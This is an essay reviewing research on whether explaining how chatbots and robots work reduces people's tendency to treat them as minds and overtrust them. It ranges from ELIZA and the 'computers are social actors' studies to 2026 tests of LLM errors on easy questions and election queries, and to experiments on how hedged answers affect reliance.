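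Two other findings complicate the advocates' case. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on the test were more receptive to AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more, so a higher opinion of its abilities doesn't explain their interest. In the last study, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to call for human qualities. People who knew less were keener to have AI write an opinionated editorial, while people who knew more were keener to have it check facts and verify sources. Knowledge seems to change what people want AI for, rather than simply making them warier. This could be a step towards trust that is specific to the task, but Tully and colleagues did not test how well AI did any of the tasks, so it is unclear whose preferences better matched its abilities.

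The studies therefore measured understanding directly, and their questions about magic measured something close to whether people attribute a mind to AI. Their main outcome was how much people wanted to use AI. They did not measure whether people trusted it the right amount or followed its wrong answers.

Tully and colleagues' results also can't show that teaching people about AI would change anything. They measured literacy but did not try to raise it, which they say is hard to do meaningfully in a short time. In one study, the link between literacy and preference for AI persisted after they adjusted for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology, desire for autonomy and gender. But people who enjoy awe may avoid finding out how things work, and sceptical people may both read up on AI and decline to use it. In either case, a course could raise test scores without making AI seem less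 magical. Even if the whole association were causal, teaching someone enough to get five more answers right would lower their preference for AI by only about half a point out of seven. To settle the question, researchers have to teach some people and not others, as they have done in later experiments with language models.

### Showing people how a robot decides

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) varied what people knew about how a robot worked. The robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched a pen for humans. Like ELIZA, it followed rules that someone could read. It had six ranked "drives", including avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and shutting down for a while to save its battery, with conditions for when each one took over. Some observers saw only the robot, while others also saw a live diagram that highlighted the drive in control. Forty-five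 people watched on video, and 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched in person.

The diagram improved understanding. The researchers scored people's accounts of the robot's behaviour on a scale from zero to six, and the average rose from 1.86 to 3.39 on video and from 1.89 to 3.52 in person. Some people still badly misunderstood the robot, including one with a science or engineering background who thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket.

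Among those who watched the video, 65% of people who had the diagram said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of people who didn't. Ratings of its intelligence hardly changed. Wortham and colleagues had expected the diagram to make people describe the robot in less human terms. They suggest that people think moving around a room is easy, and were surprised by how much planning it took. The diagram's labels may also have contributed, since "Sleep" and "Roam" describe things animals do.

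The evidence for this increase is weak. It was only borderline significant on video ($p = 0.050$), and in person the corresponding figures were 46% and 56%, which could easily differ by chance. But the experiment showed no sign of the decrease the argument predicts, even though the explanation did what it was meant to do. The argument's third step assumes that people will see a mechanism as an alternative to thinking, and some of these observers may instead have seen it as a depiction of thinking. The study did not measure trust or reliance.

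### Telling children what a robot lacks

The clearest evidence for this view comes from children. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she used the interruptions to explain what the robot lacked. After the story, for instance, she said that it was already in Nao's computer and that robots can say only what is in their computer. The other half heard remarks of the same length about related subjects, such as the creatures in fairy tales. The children then answered questions on five-point scales.

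| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has human-like capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Being with it is like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust in the robot | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness. The questions behind the largest drop closely matched what the experimenter had just told the children, so some children may have been repeating her. However, a second, differently worded measure of human-likeness also fell, from 3.53 to 2.22. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on mind attribution and a smaller one on stated trust. "Trust" here meant believing that the robot was honest and well-meaning, not that its answers were accurate. The children had no advice to accept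 or reject, so the experiment didn't measure reliance.

It is less clear that explaining the mechanism produced the effect. In earlier studies reviewed by van Straten and colleagues, letting children control a robot or watch someone program it did little or nothing to change how they saw it. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children can believe that people built and control a robot and also that it has a mind. That may be why showing children how a robot is controlled didn't dispel their belief that it had a mind, while an adult telling them it had no feelings or understanding could. If so, the effect came more from contradicting the children's belief than from explaining how the robot worked.

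Two related experiments found different effects on trust. van Straten, Peter and Kühne explained a robot's mechanism directly to some of 168 children by showing them that a person was operating it. These children saw the robot as less autonomous and less human-like, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it as the other children did. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot told some of 276 children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. Their trust and closeness both fell, and statistical analysis linked the fall to the children seeing the robot as less human-like. So it seems fairly easy to get children to attribute less of a mind to a robot, but their trust doesn't always fall too.

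### Readers and users

Weizenbaum's paper opens with an observer who loses the illusion when somebody explains a program. Later it describes a user at the terminal who actively "defends" the impression of being understood. The observer is curious about the program, while the user is thinking about a problem of their own. Somebody might read the paper, dismiss ELIZA as a curio, and still feel understood the next time they typed to it about their family. Bilofsky also treats using and studying the program as separate activities, advising people to play first and study later.

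Most of the evidence comes from people who weren't interacting with the system themselves. Inie's participants read about products, Tully's filled in questionnaires, and Wortham's watched a robot deal with somebody else. Only the children talked with a robot, and the experimenter tied many of her remarks to something it had just said or done. An adult who reads a paragraph about LLMs and then uses one for months gets much less help than those children did.

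If the user started Bilofsky's program with a special option, it automatically printed the keywords, patterns and rules behind each reply during the conversation. A designer could not explain an LLM's replies as completely in mid-conversation.

Even the children answered after the conversation had ended, in another room and to another adult. By then they could consider the robot with detachment, much as a reader would. Their ratings of its mind had dropped steeply, but they felt almost as close to it as the children who had heard about fairy tales.

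## The case that people respond socially whatever they know

In 2001, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, and her colleagues introduced thirty children to a humanoid robot named Cog. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recalls that the children treated it as a creature with needs and a sense of humour. One of its arms was broken, and they wanted to sing and dance to cheer it up. Its main developer then showed each child how Cog tracked eyes, followed movement and imitated people, including the long list of instructions behind it scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

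Turkle had no comparison group, and she describes what the children did rather than what they believed. Children can compete for a puppet's attention even when they know it is a puppet. But the episode resembles the Dutch experiment, in which children who learned what a robot lacked still felt almost as close to it.

Several writers think we should expect people to respond socially to chatbots whatever they know, though they disagree about why. The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass thought that social responses to machines were automatic. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought that people have to work to make sense of the replies they get in any conversation. Turkle and the media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin saw users playing along, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a machine as if it had beliefs is sometimes the best way to predict it. Only some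 of these explanations imply that the user is making a mistake.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

Reeves and Nass (1996) made the strongest claim, that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", that this applies to everyone, and that "thinking will not make it go away". They argued that for almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so people evolved fast reactions to social behaviour and have had no time to evolve different ones for machines. If so, someone can know that a computer has no feelings and still react to its praise.

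Their best-known evidence concerns politeness. If a teacher asks students how good a lesson was, the answers tend to be kinder than if somebody else asks. Nass and his colleagues tested whether students would be as kind to a computer, in work that they published in full in *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999). The experiment had 30 Stanford undergraduates and went as follows:

1. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew.
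2. It set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. It told the student that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it went through them.
4. The student rated the teaching and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair".

Everyone saw the same facts and got the same score, whatever their answers. The only difference was how they gave their ratings. Ten students used the computer that had taught them, ten used an identical one in another room, and ten used pencil and paper. The researchers had tried to make the tutor seem as little like a person as possible. It had no face or voice, and called itself "this computer" rather than "I".

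Students who rated a computer tutor on the machine that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6 out of ten, compared with 4.5 from those who rated it on a different machine. According to the essay *treating things like people*, the students in the first group all later denied trying to spare the computer's feelings.

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this and similar experiments. They explained the results using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness, in which a familiar cue sets off a habit and the person overlooks signs that the habit doesn't fit. They rejected the explanation that people sincerely think computers are like humans.

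One experiment in their review comes close to measuring reliance. Researchers assigned people to a blue or a green team and had them work with a computer marked with one of those colours. People were more likely to follow suggestions from a computer on their own team, although the computers differed only in colour, which is no guide to accuracy. If the result is sound, a social response changed how readily people followed a computer, and correcting their beliefs about how it worked might not have helped.

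Some critics doubted that people were responding to the computer itself. In his review of *The Media Equation*, by Reeves and Nass, Paul Dourish points out that someone who angrily throws away a newspaper isn't treating the newspaper as a social actor. Similarly, a student might have been kind to whoever wrote the tutoring program rather than to the computer. Nass and his colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, but their reasons didn't satisfy Dourish.

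As Schechtman describes the method, the researchers took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. This can show that people respond socially to computers, but not that they respond as strongly as they do to humans. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Their beliefs about the interviewer therefore affected how they responded, even if those beliefs didn't remove every social response.

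The politeness result has not held up well. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA is Nass's theory that "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script. The average rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same computer or the other one. Her sample was more than six times as large as the two original groups combined, so an effect of the size Nass reported would almost certainly have appeared.

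Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. She mentions a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. She expects people will eventually stop treating today's chatbots and robots as social actors too.

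Heyselaar notes another possible explanation, that her participants may have assumed the two computers shared data over the internet and so been polite to both. Consistent with this, both of her averages are closer to the 5.6 given by the polite participants in the original study than to the 4.5 given by the franker ones. The comparison is loose, though, since Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the tutor more. A pencil-and-paper group would have helped settle this, but she left it out because differences in the medium could themselves have affected the ratings.

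Other results are mixed. Heyselaar cites one study that found a social response to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, and others that found none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. *Media Equation Revisited* reports that 63 people showed politeness to Max, an animated character that conversed with them for ten minutes.

An LLM chatbot is more like Max than like the desktop tutor, because it holds a conversation and calls itself "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but still predicts that people will respond socially to LLMs, because they are newer and give stronger social cues. Her replication therefore weakens the claim that these responses are universal and permanent, but it doesn't show that chatbot users have stopped responding socially.

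It also gives little support to those who advocate explaining how chatbots work. Many of the original participants wrote their own programs, and knowing about computers hadn't made them any less polite. If Heyselaar is right, the response faded because people got used to computers, not because anyone explained how they work. A designer who wanted to weaken the response sooner would probably do better to remove social cues, for example by having the chatbot stop calling itself "I", than to explain how the chatbot works.

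### Garfinkel's random counsellor

Garfinkel, who worked with the ELIZA researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought Weizenbaum had explained only half of the conversation. He had been studying the other half since 1946, when he began experiments with random answers.

In a version from the late 1950s, he told people that they were trying out an alternative to psychotherapy. Each person used a microphone to ask a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem. The counsellor's answers were random. After each answer, the person commented on it with the microphone off.

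The participants heard the random answers as advice. They said they could tell at once what the counsellor meant from a single word. If an answer was puzzling, they waited for a later one to clear it up, or asked another question to find out what he "had in mind". Someone who asked whether to leave a job and heard "no", then asked whether things there would improve and heard "no" again, might conclude that the counsellor wanted them to stop expecting work to make them happy. Garfinkel found that working to make sense of the answers typically left people more satisfied with the conversation.

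He didn't think these people were unusually gullible. In his view, anyone in a conversation has to assume that the other party is competent and is responding to what was just said. People let unclear remarks pass, expecting them to become clear later. Ordinary talk depends on this, because nobody spells out everything they mean.

Garfinkel applied the idea to ELIZA at a recorded meeting in March 1968. He agreed with Weizenbaum that the program held no mysteries, since one can say exactly what it does to any text. But he said it supplied only "one half" of each exchange, and nobody would understand what it was doing until "the other violinist", the user, joined in. The rule for "my" explains how "my boyfriend made me come here" becomes "your boyfriend made you come here", but not why the user takes those words as an invitation to say more. Explaining the program therefore probably doesn't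 change how the user responds.

Garfinkel also declined to call the result a delusion. In 1964 he had argued with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought sociologists should say plainly that witches don't exist. Garfinkel replied that they had "better believe in witches", meaning that their job was to explain how witches become real for the people who fear them. He likewise treated the meaning that users found in ELIZA's replies as something they had really produced. This is a reasonable way to study conversation, but it doesn't address whether users have been misled about what the program can do, which is what matters for a safeguard.

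The random-answer experiments also don't test the effect of knowledge, because the participants believed that a counsellor was answering. They show how little a partner has to contribute for people to hear advice, but not that people would have kept hearing it after learning that the answers were random. In a 1966 grant proposal, Garfinkel listed users' belief that their partner was a human or a machine among the things a researcher could vary.

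In later notes, written after a 1969 session with LYRIC, a teaching program he had adapted for conversation, he contrasted "docile texts", such as a finished transcript, with the same exchange on its "first linear time through". Someone reading a transcript alongside the program's rules can stop at every line and see which rule produced it, but someone using the program has to answer the last line before the next one appears.

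If Garfinkel was right, no explanation of how a chatbot works will stop people from interpreting its replies as meaningful, and it would be a problem if one did. A user can't follow a chatbot's recipe without assuming that the words make sense together. The risk is that users also supply what a bad answer lacks. If a chatbot gives vague advice about a tax form, a reader may fill the gaps with details of their own situation and think the advice was specific to them.

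### Users who play along

Turkle watched people use ELIZA in the 1970s and described them in her 1984 book *The Second Self*. Some tried to trick the program and expose it as a mere machine, but many more did the opposite. She writes, in a passage quoted in Alibi's *My Old Girlfriend Eliza*, that she often saw people "trying to protect their relationship with ELIZA" by avoiding anything that would provoke a predictable response.

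Users who protected ELIZA by avoiding questions that would make it talk nonsense must have had a fair idea of which questions those were. They had learned something about how the program worked and used that knowledge to keep the illusion going, which is nearly the opposite of what Weizenbaum expected an explanation to do.

Turkle later wrote that ELIZA's simplicity had helped people see how it differed from a person. They deliberately set that difference aside, thinking, "I will talk to this program as if it were a person." At the time, the program seemed to her no more threatening than an interactive diary. She thought that students confided in it more because they distrusted the people who would understand them than because they expected the program to understand. A 74-year-old man in a nursing home gave her a similar reason for preferring to discuss his problems with a robot, saying,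 "The robot wouldn't criticize me."

Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, a draft book chapter about ELIZA, recalls that he began playing with the program as a teenager, soon after first trying it. He argues that ELIZA at first seems enormously complex, but that a longer conversation "invites play". Some users try to make the program say ridiculous things, while others feed it lines it can handle, as an improvising actor helps a weaker partner. In both cases the impression of complexity soon fades, and the user carries on for other reasons.

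On this account, the user has no false belief to correct. Explaining keyword matching to such a user is like telling a theatre audience that the actor isn't really a prince. The user would keep chatting as before, and a researcher who looked only at the chatting might wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed. Weizenbaum had asked first-time users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what he saw was probably this kind of pretence.

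Turkle came to doubt that pretending fully explained the students' behavior. By 2007 she thought she might have underestimated the connection between people and machines, and that a machine that shows interest in someone pushes their "Darwinian buttons". She wrote that the students may simply have been happy to talk to a machine, rather than pretending to talk to a person. This brings her closer to Reeves and Nass, although a person who is happy to talk to a machine isn't mistaken about what it is.

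Playing along with ELIZA was fairly harmless because it gave no advice. An LLM will recommend a dose or a tax strategy even while the user is pretending, and someone who pretends that a chatbot is a doctor may well take the pills it suggests. Their mistake would be about whether the advice is accurate, so reminding them that the doctor is imaginary might not correct it.

### When beliefs and goals predict best

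Dennett argued, starting with the 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, that people who understand a machine can have reason to attribute beliefs to it. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. People taking the physical stance use its material state and the laws of physics. Those taking the design stance assume that it will work as its designers intended. Those taking the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

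His main example was a chess computer. In principle, its next move could be calculated from the voltages in its circuits or from its program, but nobody can do either calculation in the time available. An opponent does much better by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then looking for its best move. This is just as true for the person who wrote the program, who knows exactly how the machine works and still has good reason to think that it wants to take their queen.

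Dennett thought that the stance justified attributing beliefs to something only when doing so improved our predictions. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

ELIZA mostly fails this test. A user who assumes that a sympathetic therapist is replying will predict the first few lines reasonably well, but will then wrongly expect the therapist to notice a contradiction, or to react differently to the mention of a boyfriend and the mention of a bicycle. Someone with the script can predict the replies exactly. Weizenbaum's argument works well here because his explanation gave people a better way to predict the program.

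An LLM is more like the chess computer. Nobody can calculate its next reply from its billions of learned numbers, and knowing that it predicts text rules out very few replies. A programmer who assumes that the chatbot is trying to fix a bug and knows the programming language will often guess correctly what it will do next. So it may not be a mistake to attribute a goal and some knowledge to the chatbot. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers reject that, but a user can benefit from the predictions without taking a side.

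Thinking of a chatbot as a person helps users predict what it will do, but they could rely on it too much in the particular cases where those predictions fail. A lawyer who can summarise a court decision accurately doesn't usually make up its page number, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read lawyer will expect the page number to be right. Telling this user that the chatbot has no beliefs would take away a useful way of predicting it and offer little in return. The user would gain more from learning that chatbots can invent references.

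### Hofstadter's claim and Lemoine's case

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the most pessimistic claim about whether knowledge helps. In his 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, he called the ELIZA effect "ineradicable". His simplest example is a cash machine that thanks customers when they finish. Someone might think the machine is grateful, although it is only displaying stored text.

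"Ineradicable" could describe a belief, an impression or the behavior that follows from it. The belief that cash machines feel gratitude is easy to eradicate, since hardly anyone holds it, but a faint sense of having been thanked may survive. Similarly, in some optical illusions, two lines still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them the same length. A carpenter who sees the illusion can still cut two boards correctly by trusting the ruler. Even if Hofstadter is right that the impression never disappears, explanation could still protect people from acting on it.

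The case of Blake Lemoine is a harder test because he himself came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. He was a software engineer at Google whose job included testing LaMDA, an LLM chatbot, for discriminatory language. In June 2022, after months of conversations with LaMDA, he made his belief public and published a transcript in which its replies described feelings. Google said its specialists had reviewed his evidence and disagreed. It put him on leave and then dismissed him. Commentators called his mistake an example of the ELIZA effect and blamed it on misunderstandings of the technology.

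Lemoine knew more about LLMs than most users do, so his case shows that technical knowledge doesn't guarantee protection, but not that it has no effect. Google's specialists also understood the technology, and they rejected his conclusion. We can't tell from his case how often people with his knowledge came to share his belief, because engineers who talked to LaMDA and noticed nothing remarkable had no reason to contact a newspaper.

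It also isn't clear that he misunderstood the mechanism. He told the *Washington Post* that he knew a person when he talked to one, and that it didn't matter whether they had a brain made of meat or a billion lines of code. If he thought the code was irrelevant, explaining it was unlikely to change his mind. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, and explaining how an LLM predicts text doesn't settle that question by itself.

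Lemoine's behaviour doesn't quite fit the other accounts either. He was sincere, so he wasn't playing along. The Stanford students were polite to the computer automatically and denied having any such feelings about it, whereas Lemoine had thought about the matter for months and argued for his view in public. He did rely on LaMDA's descriptions of its own feelings as evidence that it had them. An LLM learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. That bears directly on the evidence he published, though a user could accept it and still wonder whether LaMDA was conscious.

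### "Against all odds"

Weizenbaum described a limit to this effect in 1967, when he wrote that the user "will not defend his illusion (that he is being understood) against all odds" and gives it up once the replies become too hard to explain away. Garfinkel's work suggests a similar limit, in that people try to repair a conversation that has gone wrong but stop treating their partner as competent after several failures.

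Alibi's columnist thinks Weizenbaum underestimated people's capacity to mislead themselves, and cites Turkle's users as proof. But those users had to avoid the program's weak points because they knew a bad enough reply would spoil the illusion. This delayed the moment Weizenbaum described, but only as long as they stayed on safe subjects.

ELIZA's failures were easy to see because its replies stopped making sense. An LLM may never fail that visibly, since its replies can make sense and still be false. A made-up court decision, for example, reads much like a real one. A user who becomes suspicious only when a reply makes no sense will accept most of a chatbot's errors, however well they understand that it is a machine.

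In the same paper, Weizenbaum writes that DOCTOR's aim had to change from concealing its misunderstandings to revealing them. He had already written a new version of ELIZA, with a script designed to do this. In his example, a user types in formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, says that a ball has a radius of 10, and asks for its area. The program hasn't been told what a ball is, so it replies that treating the ball as a circle would be consistent with the information it has, and asks whether to go on. When the user types "no", it suggests a sphere, the user agrees, and it prints the area. The exchange shows the user a wrong assumption in time to reject it, though it doesn't explain how the program matches keywords.

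## The case that users need to know when a system fails, not how it works

Weizenbaum wanted the new script to show when it had failed to understand a user, because he thought DOCTOR routinely hid such failures. He wrote in 1967 that everyone sometimes conceals a misunderstanding, perhaps out of politeness, but that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy".

The new script had only about a dozen keywords, most of them for defining and calculating things. He says DOCTOR could perhaps have coped with the sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means", which contains five of those keywords, but the new script would reply "I didn't understand you". The new script also stopped asking questions once it had the information it needed. When the user stated that a globe is a sphere and a sphere is an object, the program printed the globe's area without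 checking anything first.

This suggests a third view of how to protect users. In Lee and See's terms, people mainly need performance information, and process information helps only if they can work out the system's performance from it. Someone who knows that a kitchen scale is unreliable below five grams can use it well without knowing how it works.

### One description for weak and strong models

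Anyone who has read ELIZA's script can predict its failures, but users of an LLM usually hear only that it predicts the next word. Red Sky Alliance's *When AI Flunks Humanity’s Hardest Test* gives this explanation and adds that there is nothing underneath "in the human sense". The explanation seems to fit the low scores the article describes on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The score was low partly by design, since the organisers had rejected any question that a leading model could answer. But Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports, and that model also produces its answers by predicting text.

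Models have since gone much further. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. It also mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, from number theory, in the proof-checking language Lean. "It predicts the next word" is as true of the models behind this work as it was of GPT-4o, but it sets no limit on what they can do, because the right next line of a proof depends on the mathematics.

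An explanation that fits both 2.7% and 48.4% doesn't help a user predict which to expect. It can also mislead. ELIZA's users were right to conclude from its script that it couldn't follow an argument. Someone who concludes the same about a 2026 model, because it only predicts words, may reject correct algebra or a sound correction to their code. This underreliance does more harm as models improve. Experiments are needed to show whether people reason this way, but nothing in the explanation would prevent it.

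A fuller explanation of how a chatbot works helps somewhat more. A user who learns that a model's training text ends at a certain date can infer that it may not know about recent events, and one who learns that it composes references rather than looking them up can infer that some will be invented. These warnings are useful, but they go out of date when developers change the product, for example by letting the chatbot search the web, and most users would need somebody else to work them out. A designer who knows that a chatbot invents references could tell users that directly.

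### Why an LLM's mistakes are hard to map

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues used the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. People in their experiment worked with a simulated AI and learned its weaknesses from feedback, without being told how it worked. They did better when the AI's mistakes fit a short rule, and when the AI was wrong every time that rule applied.

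The errors of current LLMs are much less orderly. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in "families" of four close variants.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest under this stricter test, at 92.4%.

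Some of that drop would be expected even if mistakes fell at random, because a model that is right on 97% of tries would be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. But all five models were also right at least once in every family. If each had failed the same few families every time, its consistent score would have stayed close to its single-try score, and users could have learned which tasks to avoid. As it is, someone who watches a chatbot count the mugs correctly can't be sure that it will get the next picture right.

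The one broad pattern was errors in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. So "Check anything the chatbot reads off an image" is reasonable advice, and no one could have derived it from knowing that chatbots predict the next word. The scores probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, though, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and chose those where a failure would look absurd.

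*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test closer to everyday use. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had researchers put common Google searches about the 2026 US midterm elections to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day.

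On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. NPR covered the test in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

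The same short explanation of how a chatbot works applies to all of these products, yet Gardner found that accuracy depended more on which one a voter asked than on the question. To know how much to trust their chatbot, voters would have needed its error rate on this kind of task. Results also varied by language. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

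Such rates are awkward to publish because they depend on what counts as an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice the October figure, but it includes incomplete answers, which may contain no false statements.

The causes of errors also change. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate seat that wasn't on the ballot. The chatbots often went wrong by citing inaccurate websites, some of which seemed to be partly AI-generated. Knowing how next-word prediction works would have given a user no reason to suspect those websites.

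Even an accurate error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a chatbot misstates one voting rule in three, a voter who ignores everything it says about voting will throw away a lot of correct information. The rate is useful for deciding what to check. Looking up a registration deadline on the election office's website takes a minute, and then the voter doesn't have to guess whether the chatbot was right.

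### Putting the warning on the answer

Even if nobody can say in advance which questions a chatbot will get wrong, it could still mark individual answers as doubtful. Numerical confidence scores had already helped people working with earlier AI systems. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressing doubt in ordinary words would also help people using an LLM. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers adapted from real Copilot responses and presented as the work of a fictional AI search engine. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

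One group saw only answers without a hedge. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI.

People who saw first-person hedges got an estimated 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw plain answers. With general hedges the figure was 67.9%, which was not significantly better than plain answers. The group without any AI scored 74.2%, so even with first-person hedges, people did only about as well as they would have without the system. But the system was wrong half the time, and users of a more accurate one would presumably have done better than people without AI.

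The researchers' exploratory analysis separates the two kinds of mistake:

| What people saw | Gave the same answer when the AI was wrong | Gave a different answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
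| General group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| No AI answers | 35.3% | 22.1% |

The last row shows how often people would have matched the AI's wrong answers by coincidence. About a third of those who never saw these answers made the same mistakes, so the 67% in the first row isn't all overreliance. Hedges lowered that figure to around 50%, which still left a good deal of overreliance.

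Kim and colleagues placed the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so a hedge carried no information about accuracy. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, following it less often at random would have left people's scores unchanged. The improvement probably came from people checking the answers themselves. Those in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

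Uninformative hedges would lower users' accuracy with a better system. If their effects stayed the same size as in the first-person group, this would happen whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. To help users of a chatbot that is usually right, hedges have to fall mainly on its wrong answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked whether a model could supply hedges of that kind. A model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but users normally don't see that probability. The researchers compared these probabilities with the confidence of 301 people who read the models' answers and explanations. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, which were either multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

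The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, whereas people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

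Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for any safeguard that works by giving users more to read.

The researchers then had the models produce answers in different tones, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the tone matched the model's probability, people's confidence tracked accuracy more closely. But people's answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better once they doubted the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have another way to find the right one, as Kim's participants did.

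Small changes in wording greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it followed "I am certain it's" and never when it followed "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They relied on it 92% of the time after "I'm quite sure" but only 52% after "I'm pretty sure", which was less than the 68% for the noncommittal "I would answer". Kim's participants, however, agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher agreement is that Kim's hedges introduced a full, fluent paragraph with links. Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests that such a paragraph could restore some of the confidence the hedge had removed.

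Marking the doubtful parts of an answer, instead of hedging the whole of it, can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks at several levels of detail. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, and the researchers concluded that they can raise acceptance without helping people detect errors. Marks on the relations stated in an answer left agreement unchanged, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, whereas the hedges in Kim's study had prompted people to check.

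### Confident errors and tired users

The most serious objection is that a model can be wrong without signalling any uncertainty. In Steyvers's tests, the models gave a wrong answer a higher probability than a right one in roughly a quarter of comparisons, and they were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the hedges models produce unprompted are a poor guide to their accuracy.

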